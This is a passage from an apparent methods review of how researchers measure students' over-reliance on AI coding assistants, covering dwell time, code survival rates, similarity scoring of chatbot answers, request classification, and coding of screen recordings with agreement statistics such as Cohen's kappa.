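Dwell time is an attractive measure because it is already available in the log and seems to reflect thought. Hutchison and colleagues describe its relationship to performance inconsistently. In their results, students with shorter dwell times passed slightly more tests, and the researchers conclude that dwell time doesn't seem directly related to critical engagement. In their discussion, they associate longer dwell times with "slightly improved task performance". The coefficient of −0.17 is consistent with the results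 section, but it is too small to be strong evidence for either claim.

Fast acceptances and fast rejections are both ambiguous. A student who presses Tab on `count++;` after half a second may not have read it, or she may have been about to type it and only needed to recognise it. For rejections, Hutchison and colleagues point to "negative expertise", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what to avoid. An experienced student can dismiss `count--;` at a glance, while a beginner may spend ten seconds working out why the assistant suggested subtracting.

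A long dwell time can also have causes unrelated to the suggestion. A student may have paused to reread the assignment when the suggestion appeared. The timer then runs until she types, clicks or runs something, whether or not she has looked at the grey text. The average dwell time was 12.2 seconds, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1. Twelve seconds is a long time to read a single line of Java, and students ignored about half of the suggestions, so they probably spent much of that time thinking about something else.

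Some programmers accept quickly because they intend to check later. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants worked with Copilot for up to about 20 minutes, then immediately watched the recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They labelled 61 moments as putting off thinking about a suggestion. The probability that they later edited accepted code was 0.53 when they had put off thinking about it, compared with 0.18 when they had checked it before accepting. The suggestions they put off were not longer on average than the ones they checked first.

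They had sensible reasons for waiting. Grey text lacks the colouring that makes code easier to read, and a suggestion may make no sense until the next one arrives. In one session, Copilot built up a class line by line, and one line called a method that it had not yet suggested. Clover's students saw only single lines, so they may often have been in the same position. Hutchison and colleagues note that the negative correlation between runs and dwell time fits this, because some students may have accepted quickly and then run the program to see whether it worked. By the process definition, these students were not over-relying if those runs were a real check, even though their short dwell times would make them look careless.

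A student who instantly rejects `count--;` and one who instantly accepts it have the same dwell time, so a session average can't distinguish them. Researchers can at least report dwell times separately for accepted and rejected suggestions, and for ordinary suggestions and checks. Looking at the next few events in the log also helps distinguish a quick Tab followed by a test run from one followed by another quick Tab.

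### How much accepted code survives

If programmers often check after accepting, researchers can look at what remains of a suggestion some time later. Ziegler and colleagues define a persistence rate, which is the share of accepted suggestions that are still unchanged after a given number of seconds. They also define a fuzzy version for suggestions that are mostly unchanged. This uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A suggestion is mostly unchanged if that distance is below 33%. Averaged over about 2,000 Copilot users in early 2022, the rates were:

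| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

More than a third of accepted suggestions had changed within 30 seconds, usually only slightly. Measuring survival at 30 seconds would give a noticeably different result from measuring it at ten minutes, so studies should report the interval they used.

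The fuzzy measure is particularly weak on the short lines that beginners see. A student who corrects `count--;` to `count++;` substitutes two of the eight characters, a distance of 25%. The suggestion therefore counts as mostly unchanged, although the student has reversed what it does.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) uses a "strong acceptance rate" to score suggestions from Lightspeed, which suggests code in Ansible, a language for automating the setup of computers. The suggestions average about six lines. A suggestion counts only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical parts unchanged. In Ansible, the critical part is the name of the module, which determines what the step does. For a Java exercise, a researcher might treat the operators and loop conditions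 as critical.

Sahoo and colleagues applied the rule to 62,099 suggestions shown to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. Users initially accepted 40,938, or 65.9%. They later deleted 7,436 of those, changed at least half of another 2,713, and changed the module name in 306 that otherwise had only minor edits. That left a strong acceptance rate of 49.1%. Users kept 24,811 suggestions without editing them, so a rule as strict as Clover's would give about 40% on the same logs.

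Sahoo and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted suggestions because they were hard to review as grey text, or may have been trying out different prompts and throwing away the results. The deletions therefore don't necessarily mean that users changed their minds about the quality of the code.

Researchers can also measure what proportion of each suggestion survives, instead of sorting suggestions into kept and lost. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. They calculated how much of each completion remained by counting the characters that the developer removed or replaced. Most completions were either almost intact or gone. Developers abandoned 31% within the first 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion altogether. An average would describe few of these completions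 well. For example, if half survived whole and half disappeared, average survival would be 50% even though no completion was half kept. Liang and colleagues also sorted the edits by purpose and found that 56% changed what the code did, while 10% only customised details such as names and values.

Logs that leave out rejected completions can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. A survival rate is the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the code, so a student who accepts only one line all afternoon and keeps it has a survival rate of 100%. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the same agent-written code could look either longer-lasting than human code or quicker to need changes, depending on the tracking method, weighting, time window and comparison.

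High survival can be a bad sign with beginners. Professionals who leave a line alone have usually decided that it works, but a student may leave `count--;` alone because she can't see what is wrong with it or never looked. Low survival is ambiguous too, since a student may learn something from a suggestion that she then rewrites. Ziegler and colleagues similarly suggest that a template to tinker with may be more useful to professionals than a correct but obvious line. In their survey, how productive developers felt had a correlation of 0.24 with acceptance rate and zero with the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes.

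### What professional logs add

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* uses six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. The logs contain 66,329 suggestions according to the abstract, but 66,239 according to the dataset description. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on these logs to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it.

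The network's predictions of whether developers would accept a suggestion were right 97.3% of the time. Always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%, because developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test data. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%.

One of the network's inputs was the share of suggestions the developer had accepted over the previous seven days. Removing this input lowered accuracy on the original test data by 6.5 percentage points, most of the way back to 90%. Only the editor version mattered more. The company had confirmed that newer editors tended to come with newer versions of the AI model, so the editor version was probably a proxy for the model version. Developers accepted more suggestions from the older versions.

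Most features of the immediate situation, including the suggestion's length and its similarity to the code above it, made little difference. The network could predict most decisions from who the developer was and which version they were using, without any information about whether the suggestion was correct. Correctness may still have influenced the developers, since better models produce more correct code. But a person's acceptance rate evidently reflects a good deal besides their judgment of individual lines.

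Clover's students had only the warm-up to form habits with the tool, so their rates may reflect first use more than settled habit. A student who tries every suggestion in the first hour could become selective by the end of term, or the reverse. Hutchison and colleagues therefore recommend following students over several assignments.

Clover displayed roughly 4,000 suggestions in total, but one student's 73 decisions are not independent evidence about students in general, because a student who tends to press Tab will keep doing so. Hutchison and colleagues avoided treating decisions as independent by reducing each session to one set of rates before computing correlations. A researcher who instead analyses every suggestion separately needs a statistical model that groups suggestions by student. Otherwise a handful of heavy users can make a result look far more certain than it is.

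## Scoring whether a student followed a chatbot's answer

Researchers have to use the changes in a student's code to infer what she did with a chatbot's answer. The editor can record her pressing Tab to accept an inline suggestion, but the log has no "accepted" event for a chat answer, which she may paste, retype, borrow one idea from or ignore.

Suppose a student working on the counting loop has written `if (n < 0) count = 1;`. Her program never reports more than one negative number, so she asks a chatbot what is wrong, and it tells her to write `count++;` instead. To score this exchange, a researcher would:

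1. Find the advice. One answer may contain a corrected line, an explanation and a remark about variable names, and the student may follow only some of it.
2. Take her code from just before the answer and from the next time she ran or submitted the program.
3. Look for anything in the later version that matches the answer and wasn't there before, whether she pasted or retyped it.
4. Judge whether the answer was right and whether it addressed her problem.
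5. Decide whether she used all of it, part of it or none.

Pasted code is easy to trace to a chatbot's answer. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, logged the clipboard on both the chatbot page and the exercise page. They paired each copy with the paste that directly followed it and checked that the two texts matched. Retyped code leaves no copy and paste to match, so researchers have to compare the student's code with the answer.

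### Text similarity and false positives

Researchers can compare the two by edit distance, counting either characters, as the Levenshtein distance does, or whole lines. A similarity score instead expresses how much two texts have in common. Rahe and Maalej used a measure called Ratcliff/Obershelp, which finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search on the text to the left and right of it:

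```
similarity = 2 × characters matched / (length of text A + length of text B)
```

The researchers chose this measure because it is less sensitive than some other measures to deleting or reordering whole statements. Before comparing the two texts, they cut each one down to the body of the relevant function, standardised the spacing and removed line comments.

Here is how some versions of the student's line compare with the chatbot's `if(n<0)count++;`, with spaces removed:

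| Student's line | Characters matched | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if(n<0)count=1;` (before she asked) | 13 | 87% |
| `if(n<0)count++;` | 15 | 100% |
| `if(n<0)count+=1;` | 14 | 90% |
| `if(n<0)count--;` | 13 | 87% |
| `if(v<0)neg++;` | 10 | 71% |

The last line does the same thing as the chatbot's line with different variable names, but it scores lower than the line that subtracts. Edit distance has the same problem, because renaming the variables takes six edits and reversing the operator takes only two.

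The bigger problem is false positives. The student's line was already 87% similar before she asked for help, because there is only one natural way to write it. If she closed the chat without reading the answer and worked out the fix herself, she would still score 90% or 100%. One remedy is to score solutions from students who had no chatbot. If theirs also average around 90%, a score of 90% is little evidence of copying.

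Rahe and Maalej warn that even heavily modified submissions will resemble generated code when an exercise has few possible solutions. They reviewed submissions by hand and found that those scoring above 90% were unmistakably close to the chatbot's code, so they called these close matches. That threshold suits their exercise but would be too low for the counting loop, where `count+=1` scores just above it.

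Comparing students' submissions with one another is even less reliable. *PasteTrace* (2025) describes a course in which MOSS, a program that looks for similar submissions, flagged five students' work at about 50% similarity. One of the five had made no large pastes from outside. The five did not include two students who had copied a fractal program from ChatGPT without changing it.

Longer programs are easier to judge. Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, collected chat transcripts and final code from an introductory Python class at Purdue University. Students had one 50-minute lecture to complete a number-guessing game and could use any chatbot. A researcher compared each program with all the code in the student's chat and put it in one of five categories:

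| Category | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Direct copy | 119 |
| Minor changes, such as renaming variables | 6 |
| AI code with targeted fixes | 5 |
| AI code with substantially changed logic | 6 |
| Independent code | 10 |

The instructor had supplied a partly completed program, which made everyone's solutions more alike and makes it harder to tell whether AI made students' code more uniform. The 119 direct copies are still probably classified correctly, because a student is unlikely to match a chatbot word for word across a whole game by chance. Shao and colleagues also tried having GPT-5 assign the categories, but its choices agreed too poorly with human judgments, probably because the AI code was scattered across each conversation.

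### An exercise the chatbot couldn't solve

Rahe and Maalej wanted an exercise that students couldn't finish just by pasting the chatbot's answer. They gave first-semester students at the University of Hamburg a Java class with a method that didn't check for `null`, Java's value for "no object". Students first had to write code that triggered the resulting error, then add the missing check. Passing `null` wherever possible didn't work, so they had to trace the code. The chatbot, GPT-3.5, generated 80 solutions to the first problem during the experiment, and only 8.8% were correct. Of its 13 solutions to the second problem, 76.9% were correct.

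The analysis covers 37 students, 23 of whom used the chatbot. Students could submit code as often as they liked and immediately saw automatic test results each time. On the first problem, submissions from students whose chats already contained generated code were on average 65% similar to that code.

Comparing consecutive submissions is more informative. When the chatbot had generated code between two submissions, the second was closer to that code than to the first in 62% of cases. Consecutive submissions were 64.1% similar if the student had used the chatbot in between and 82.2% similar if not. Rahe and Maalej conclude that students using the chatbot tended to follow its suggestions even when these took a completely different approach, while the others improved their solutions gradually. Some of this difference might exist without a chatbot, though, because students often ask for help when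 they are stuck, which is also a reason to start again.

The researchers also labelled these changes by hand, since a similarity score treats a renamed variable much like a replaced instruction:

| What the student took from the chatbot | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| All the code, with no change in meaning | 54.3% |
| An approach from the generated solution | 13.6% |
| The syntax of a general example | 11.1% |
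| Advice from a written explanation | 2.5% |
| Nothing discernible | 18.5% |

These labels are stronger evidence of copying than the similarity scores. Nearly a fifth of the changes made after a chat had no discernible connection to the advice, so a change after a chat doesn't necessarily mean the student used it. The percentages are consistent with a total of 81 changes, made by at most 23 students, so a few students who copied often could have a large effect on the results.

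Under the outcome definition, most of this copying was over-reliance, because nearly all the generated solutions to the first problem were wrong. Under the process definition, this is less clear. Students could test code by submitting it without penalty, so a student who pasted a solution and read the test result did check it. Doing this repeatedly is harder to defend. The most common pattern in the logs was a wrong submission, then a request for code, then another wrong submission. Although 65.2% of chatbot users submitted a close match to generated code at some point, no one submitted generated code on the first attempt, so most seem to have turned to copying after their own attempts failed.

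A student can fail to follow a chatbot's advice and still get a high similarity score. In one case, the chatbot gave a student a correct solution, but its first line contained the word `static`, which the test didn't allow. When the student reported the error, the chatbot supplied a version without it. The student copied only the body of the new version, leaving `static` in place, and repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there. The student submitted a correct solution nine minutes after the chatbot's first correct answer. Rahe and Maalej's similarity measure compares only function bodies, so it would score the failed attempts as near-perfect copies of a working solution.

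### The 315 quiz conversations

Similarity does not show whether the advice was good. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also judged the advice in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, a field study of 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT-4. In autumn 2023, students answered quiz questions for 30 minutes with the chatbot in place of their usual human study partners. The quizzes covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, but not programming, so the scoring method is useful here but the counts are not evidence about how students use code.

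The researchers asked four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Was the chatbot factually right? Did it address what the student asked? Did she follow it? Was her final answer right? They treated wrong answers as irrelevant by definition, which leaves 12 possible combinations:

| Chatbot's answer | Followed? | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | Yes | 65 (appropriate reliance) | 66 (failed application) |
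| Right and relevant | No | 35 (independent success) | 46 (inappropriate self-reliance) |
| Right but irrelevant | Yes | 1 (semi-dependent) | 1 (inappropriate reliance) |
| Right but irrelevant | No | 6 (self-corrected success) | 39 (unguided failure) |
| Wrong | Yes | 17 (serendipitous success) | 13 (inappropriate reliance) |
| Wrong | No | 9 (self-corrected success) | 17 (total failure) |

Students followed the chatbot in about 52% of conversations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliance was low overall and that students did not over-rely. They also report more cases of inappropriate self-reliance (46) than of inappropriate reliance.

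The chatbot was right and relevant far more often than it was wrong, so students had many more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The rates of the two errors were almost the same. Inappropriate self-reliance occurred in 22% of the 212 conversations with right and relevant answers, and students followed a wrong answer to a wrong result in 23% of the 56 conversations with wrong answers. If the student's final answer is left out, as in the four-cell table, students followed wrong advice in 30 of 56 cases (54%) and rejected right, relevant advice in 81 of 212 (38%), so they over-relied at a higher rate than they under-relied. "Low reliance" reasonably describes how little many students used the chatbot, since 87 of the 182 consulted it for only one question, but it doesn't show that they were good at spotting its mistakes.

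The 54% may be too high because of how the researchers labelled the conversations. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, but GPT-4o answered the other three questions, after agreeing with human labels more than 85% of the time in a check. The researchers told GPT-4o to mark the chatbot as wrong if any of its answers in the conversation was wrong. If the chatbot made a mistake and then corrected it, a student who used the correction would count as having followed wrong advice. This could explain some of the 17 "serendipitous" successes.

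"Following" is also ambiguous. In one example, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and the chatbot correctly answered that it divides heat by temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius instead of kelvins. Zheng and colleagues label this a failed application, meaning that the student followed correct advice but still got the question wrong, yet they explain the error by saying that the student did not follow the advice. The same ambiguity would arise if a programmer copied a suggested `count++;` but put it outside the `if`. A codebook for programming studies should specify whether that counts as following.

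### Classifying what students ask for

Researchers can also classify students' requests as instrumental or executive, a distinction from research on help-seeking. In an instrumental request, such as "Why is my total never more than 1?", a student wants just enough help to continue on her own. In an executive request, she wants someone else to finish the job, as in "Write this loop for me."

Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel used this distinction in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2026), a study led from Delft University of Technology. They followed 18 students at one Dutch high school and a comparison group of 19 at another. Both groups had a chatbot in their programming notebook that was instructed to act as a tutor and avoid giving direct solutions. The students took exams on the same concepts without the chatbot.

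In the main group, students whose requests were more often executive tended to have lower midterm grades (Spearman's rho = −0.851, a very strong correlation). Instrumental requests had almost no correlation with grades (−0.052). The total number of requests also correlated negatively with grades (−0.502), but not significantly once the researchers controlled for previous programming experience. They don't report the same adjustment for executive requests, so part of the −0.851 may reflect struggling students asking for solutions more often. In the comparison group, the correlation for executive requests was −0.260, which could be due to chance. An AI classifier with 84% accuracy labelled that group's requests, and its mistakes would tend to weaken any real correlation.

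After the midterm, the main group discussed the two kinds of request in class, and each student reviewed their own requests with a researcher. Among the 14 students with data from before and after, the share of executive requests fell significantly. The average exam grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56, which was not statistically significant. One student, called Sam in the study, went from 58% executive requests to 64% instrumental ones, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues suggest that asking better questions may not make up for gaps in basic knowledge. Students who knew a researcher was looking at their requests may also have learned to word them differently without changing much else.

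A request label describes what a student wanted from the chatbot, which may differ from what she did with its answer. The Delft chatbot was supposed to withhold solutions, so a student who made an executive request may have had nothing to copy. In the Hamburg experiment, 97.1% of generated solutions came with an explanation, so even a student who asked only for code could usually read one and learn from it.

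### The Houston case study

In *Student-AI Interaction* (2024), Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues labelled both students' requests to ChatGPT and what the students did with the responses. Fifteen CS1 students at the University of Houston had an hour to solve three Python tasks, with ChatGPT available inside the editor. The researchers logged the students' chats and edits, and recorded their screens and faces.

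The students sent 60 prompts. Twenty asked for the entire solution, 19 asked about programming concepts, 11 were about debugging and 10 were about the logic of the program. The researchers sorted the students' reactions into three categories:

- In 18 cases, the student accepted the whole response with no visible sign of evaluating it.
- In 23 cases, the student took an idea from the response and wrote their own code.
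- In 19 cases, the student read the response, used none of it and wrote another prompt.

The researchers call the last category "reject and retry", but a new prompt doesn't always mean the student rejected the answer. A student who learns how to round a number and then asks how to round it to one decimal place may have been happy with the first answer. Video helps because it shows whether the student stopped to read, though not what she thought of the answer.

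Students completed 40 solutions, 29 of them with ChatGPT's help. Nineteen of those 29 were correct, compared with eight of the 11 they wrote without it. Students could choose when to use ChatGPT and may have done so on the tasks they found harder, so the difference doesn't show that it made their work worse.

Amoozadeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 wholly accepted responses were wrong, so that count measures compliance, not over-reliance. The difference matters for four students who each pasted the full description of all three tasks into ChatGPT at the start. Two got every task right, one got two right, and one got every task wrong. Under the outcome definition, only the last two could have over-relied, but under the learning definition, all four probably did.

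### Tracing review comments to later changes

Some assistants comment on code that students have already written. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied one such assistant at the University of Melbourne. It reviewed pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a team's shared code. The participants were Master's students building software for real clients, so they were well past the beginner stage.

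The researchers measured responses with an action rate:

```
action rate = pull requests with a new commit after the first AI comment
              / pull requests that received an AI review
```

Oliveira and colleagues use the action rate as a sign of responsiveness. It was 32% in 2023 (24 of 75) and 33% in 2024 (33 of 100). However, any later commit (a saved set of changes) to the same pull request counts, even if it is unrelated to the comment.

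In one example the researchers trace in detail, the AI posted four comments at 07:08, and the students made ten commits between 07:14 and 07:47. The researchers see a direct match between the two. In the condensed version they print, however, the comments are mostly requests for better documentation, while the commit messages cover matters such as form handling, login checks and automated style warnings, but not documentation. The students may have been responding to the review or finishing work they had already planned.

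To tell these apart, a researcher could find the lines each comment refers to, check whether later commits changed them, and judge whether the changes followed the comment. It would also help to know how often pull requests without an AI review receive further commits. If about a third of them do, an action rate of 33% is weak evidence that the AI's comments led to the commits. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, because students should ignore comments that are wrong.

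### When nobody saved the chat

Teachers often have only the submitted code. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Editrail, surveyed 27 instructors, and 12 said they checked for AI use manually, looking for clues such as syntax the course hadn't taught. This check will miss a lot of AI-written code. When Rahe and Maalej had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the assignments in the Hamburg course, most of the code used only what a student would have known at that point.

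A history of submissions gives researchers more evidence. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,066 submissions for one task in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University. The task stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, five before ChatGPT's release and five after. Almost all the students were at graduate level, and the course banned AI on individual projects.

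The researchers counted the lines each student changed between the starter code and the first submission, and then between successive submissions. They reasoned that chatbots tend to rewrite parts of a program that nobody asked them to change, so pasting in their answers should produce larger edits. The average number of changed lines nearly tripled between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, and final solutions grew longer. Scores on the task hardly changed, since nearly everyone already got full marks.

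The timing fits widespread AI use, but the researchers say they can't determine whether any particular student used AI. Students may also have obtained solutions from people who took the course earlier. Larger edits correlated with slightly lower scores on individual projects (−0.16), but this was already true before ChatGPT. A student who makes large edits may be pasting from a chatbot or just working less methodically, as some students always have.

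## Labelling behaviour in screen recordings and observed sessions

Suppose a screen recording shows the student with the counting loop press Tab to accept `count++;`, pause for six seconds and start a new line. An activity log would also record the pause, but someone watching the recording might see her trace the loop with her cursor or hear her mutter "up by one". The viewer still has to decide whether this counts as checking the suggestion. Researchers make such decisions by labelling each part of a session according to a codebook, and many test whether two people choose the same labels.

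### From a recording to a sequence

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the session into episodes. One might start when a suggestion appears and end when the student has dealt with it.
2. Watch a few sessions and draft a codebook, borrowing labels from earlier studies where they fit.
3. Have two people label the same episodes without consulting each other.
4. Calculate how often they agree.
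5. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definitions that caused them, and repeat with new episodes until agreement is high enough to divide up the rest.
6. Look for sequences of labels that recur.

A codebook might define a suggestion as "unchecked" if the student keeps it and moves on without running the program, editing the line or commenting on it. The entry also has to cover borderline cases, such as when the student writes three more lines and runs the program two minutes later. Both researchers could reasonably label that suggestion checked or unchecked, but they have to use the same label.

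How researchers divide a session affects every later count. *Observing Without Doing* (Hak, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) started a new segment whenever a student's focus or goal shifted, which produced 552 segments averaging 49 seconds. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) treated each request for AI code as one unit, which produced 1,666 units. A student who worked for ten minutes without requesting AI code would add several segments to the first count but nothing to the second.

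The order of the labels matters because students with identical totals can behave very differently. Suppose two students each accept five suggestions, make five edits and delete five lines. One accepts and edits five good lines, then deletes five old ones. The other accepts a line, edits it and deletes it, five times in a row. A researcher can tell that the second student is stuck only from the order. Researchers at Anthropic have grouped screen recordings into patterns of this kind.

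### How far two people agree

Suppose two researchers label 100 episodes as "checked" or "unchecked". Each chooses "unchecked" for 50 of them, and they agree on 80:

| | B says unchecked | B says checked |
|---|---|---|
| A says unchecked | 40 | 10 |
| A says checked | 10 | 40 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but they would have agreed on about half the episodes by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

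```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

chance agreement = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

kappa = (0.8 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.6
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose each researcher labels only 10 episodes "unchecked", and none of their choices overlap. They still agree on 80 of the 100 episodes, even though they never agree that an episode is "unchecked". Chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa is −0.11.

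Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreements instead:

```
alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

For the 100 episodes in the table, alpha is also about 0.6. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two labellers and missing labels. It can also give large disagreements more weight than small ones. This is useful when the labels record how much of the AI code a beginner used, because mistaking "used all of it" for "used most of it" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "used none".

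High agreement shows that two people can apply a definition consistently, but the definition may still be a poor one. They could both label every fast Tab press "unchecked", even when the student had already read the line.

Some researchers use reflexive thematic analysis and deliberately don't calculate agreement. They keep merging, splitting and redefining labels as they get to know the data, and they treat their own interpretation as part of the method. An agreement score would mean little because two people would have no fixed codebook to apply independently. The researchers compare and discuss their labels in meetings instead. This is a good way to discover behaviours that nobody has described before, but a weak basis for measuring how often they occur.

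### The first Copilot sessions

*It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to observe CS1 students using Copilot on a typical assignment, and it used reflexive thematic analysis. In April 2022, 19 students at a US university, none of whom had used Copilot before, each had 30 minutes to write a C++ program based on Minesweeper. The program reads a grid of mines and empty squares, then replaces each empty square with the number of mines next to it.

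The students thought aloud while one researcher in the room took notes. The team didn't record screens or sound because of ethics-board considerations, so nobody can count the behaviours again.

The notes contain 93 accepts, where a student pressed Tab, and 64 rejects, where a student saw a suggestion and kept typing something unrelated. All 19 students accepted a suggestion at least once, and 17 rejected one at least once.

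The count of 157 is lower than the number of suggestions that Copilot displayed, so 93 divided by 157 (59%) is not an acceptance rate. It works out at about eight suggestions per student in half an hour, whereas one student in a later study by the same group saw 20 in under seven minutes. Copilot keeps changing its suggestions as the student types, and an observer taking notes will miss most of those that the student doesn't react to. The 93 accepts also include code that students deleted moments later, but not suggestions that they typed out by hand.

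Prather and colleagues named the retyping of a displayed suggestion the "slow accept", and Clover now detects it automatically. One student typed a `for` loop that Copilot was displaying, pressed Tab to accept its contents, and later typed the next loop by hand. The researchers suggest that beginners may hesitate to insert large amounts of code they didn't write. They also point out that typing code can be useful practice, whereas Jin and colleagues class retyping as passive in their codebook.

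Thirteen of the 19 students deleted code they had just accepted, without changing it first. Prather and colleagues call this backtracking and see it as a sign that beginners accept suggestions before reviewing them carefully. That is plausible, but some students may have accepted code intending to check it afterwards, as some Copilot users in *Reading Between the Lines* did.

The researchers also describe two longer patterns:

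- **Shepherding** means spending most of the session trying to get the assistant to produce the code the student thinks she needs. In the counting exercise, a student might keep rewording the comment `// add one if n is negative` until Copilot suggests the right line.
- **Drifting** means moving from one suggestion to the next without a direction of one's own. A student might accept `count--;`, change it to `count = n;`, delete it, accept a second loop that she doesn't need, and delete that too.

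The researchers regard shepherding as a possible sign of over-reliance. Both patterns would be hard to label consistently, because slow accepts, edits and deletions can belong to either, and an observer has to infer whether the student has a goal. The researchers don't say how they judged what took up most of a student's time, or how many students showed each pattern. Their 2024 paper describes shepherding differently, as over-reliance in which novices rarely write any code of their own, so anyone who uses the term should say which definition they mean.

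### What eye tracking added

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) recorded students' screens and eye movements for *The Widening Gap*. Twenty-one CS1 students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads numbers until it reaches a zero, then reports whether more were positive or negative. They could use Copilot and ChatGPT, which their instructor had demonstrated in class.

The initial codebook had 15 labels, including six stages of solving a programming problem and five difficulties that beginners have with managing their own thinking. One is refusing to abandon a wrong program because it seems nearly finished. Two researchers separately labelled each line of the observation notes while watching a replay. The replay showed the student's gaze as red circles that grew the longer the student looked at one spot. The researchers discussed their disagreements after each session and reached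 a kappa of 0.74 after the fourth.

While labelling, the researchers added three difficulties related to AI. "Interruption" means that constant suggestions break the student's concentration, "mislead" means that the tool leads her to a wrong approach, and "progression" means that she has fallen behind in the course without realising it. If they added these after the fourth session, the 0.74 doesn't cover them. For seven students, the paper's table lists "progression" where the account of the session describes "interruption", or the reverse, probably because someone swapped the two labels when compiling the table.

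The gaze data can distinguish students whose activity logs would look alike. One student started typing without looking at a long suggestion from Copilot. Another glanced at suggestions before ignoring them, and said "No I don't want that" about one. Both would appear in a log as ignoring a suggestion, but only the second had evaluated it. A third student kept looking back and forth between ChatGPT's program and their own, but matched up the wrong parts. While writing the inside of a loop, this student looked at the part of ChatGPT's code that decides what to print.

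The 10 students who had at least one of the difficulties took an average of 22.7 minutes, compared with 12.0 for the other 11. The gap is partly due to the fact that students who work for longer have more time to show a difficulty.

Prather and colleagues also report that struggling students accepted an average of 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for students who had no difficulties. Those averages match the individual figures only if one struggling student, the only one who didn't finish, is counted among the students who had no difficulties. Moving that student to the struggling group changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%. The remaining gap is due to three struggling students who accepted between 46% and 53%, since the other seven averaged 25%, the same as the students who had no difficulties.

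What the students accepted seems to have mattered more than how often they accepted. One student read the suggestions carefully, found that they fitted the plan, accepted 33% of them and finished in five minutes. Another accepted only 22% but took almost 23 minutes, having misread the exercise as a question about odd and even numbers. Copilot completed nearly all of that incorrect program. A third student accepted 31%, entirely by slow accepts, which a count of Tab presses would have missed.

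All but one of the 21 students finished the problem. In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 ran out of time. Prather and colleagues believe that most of the struggling students finished because of AI and thought they understood more than they did. This is a reasonable reading of the sessions, but the researchers didn't test what students could do afterwards without help.

### Coding approaches derived from logs

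Kazemitabaar and colleagues applied similar labels to logs of code edits, program runs and AI requests, which they replayed in a custom viewer. The logs came from 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never used a text-based programming language. Over three weeks, the learners worked through up to 45 Python tasks. They could type a request to OpenAI's Codex, and the generated code appeared at their cursor.

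Two researchers separately labelled 13.2% of the data and agreed on 87% of it. The 0.80 threshold they cite applies to alpha, not to simple percentage agreement. With two equally common labels, 87% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.74, but if one label covered 90% of cases, kappa would be about 0.28.

The researchers then assigned each completed task to one of four approaches. After each task, learners had to modify the program without AI, which gives a second score:

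| Approach | Share of tasks | Score on the task | Score on the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole solution | 46% | 96% | 62% |
| Several requests, one for each part | 6% | 76% | 55% |
| Some code from AI, some written by hand | 19% | 77% | 73% |
| All code written by hand | 29% | 63% | 73% |

Learners who requested a whole solution nearly always got the task right, but did worse at modifying it than those who wrote their own code. According to the abstract, learners who requested a whole solution had the lowest modification scores, but those who made several requests scored even lower. Learners chose their own approach and may have chosen differently for harder tasks, so the table doesn't show that the approach caused the difference.

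Learners also took tests without AI immediately after the training and a week later. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared each learner's scores with how often they had used each approach and found no significant relationships, though learners tended to score higher if they more often mixed their own code with AI code and lower if they more often requested whole solutions. With 33 learners, both trends could be due to chance. Stronger learners may also have preferred to write part of the code themselves, which could explain the trends.

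The amount of over-reliance in these logs depends heavily on the definition. In 400 tasks, learners copied the task description into a request and submitted the generated code without writing any themselves, and most of these probably count under the learning definition. For the process definition, the relevant cases are the 63 in which learners submitted AI code without running it, though they may have read it first. For the outcome definition, the researchers identified 72 cases in which Codex produced incorrect code that learners should have deleted, and learners kept it in 27 of them.

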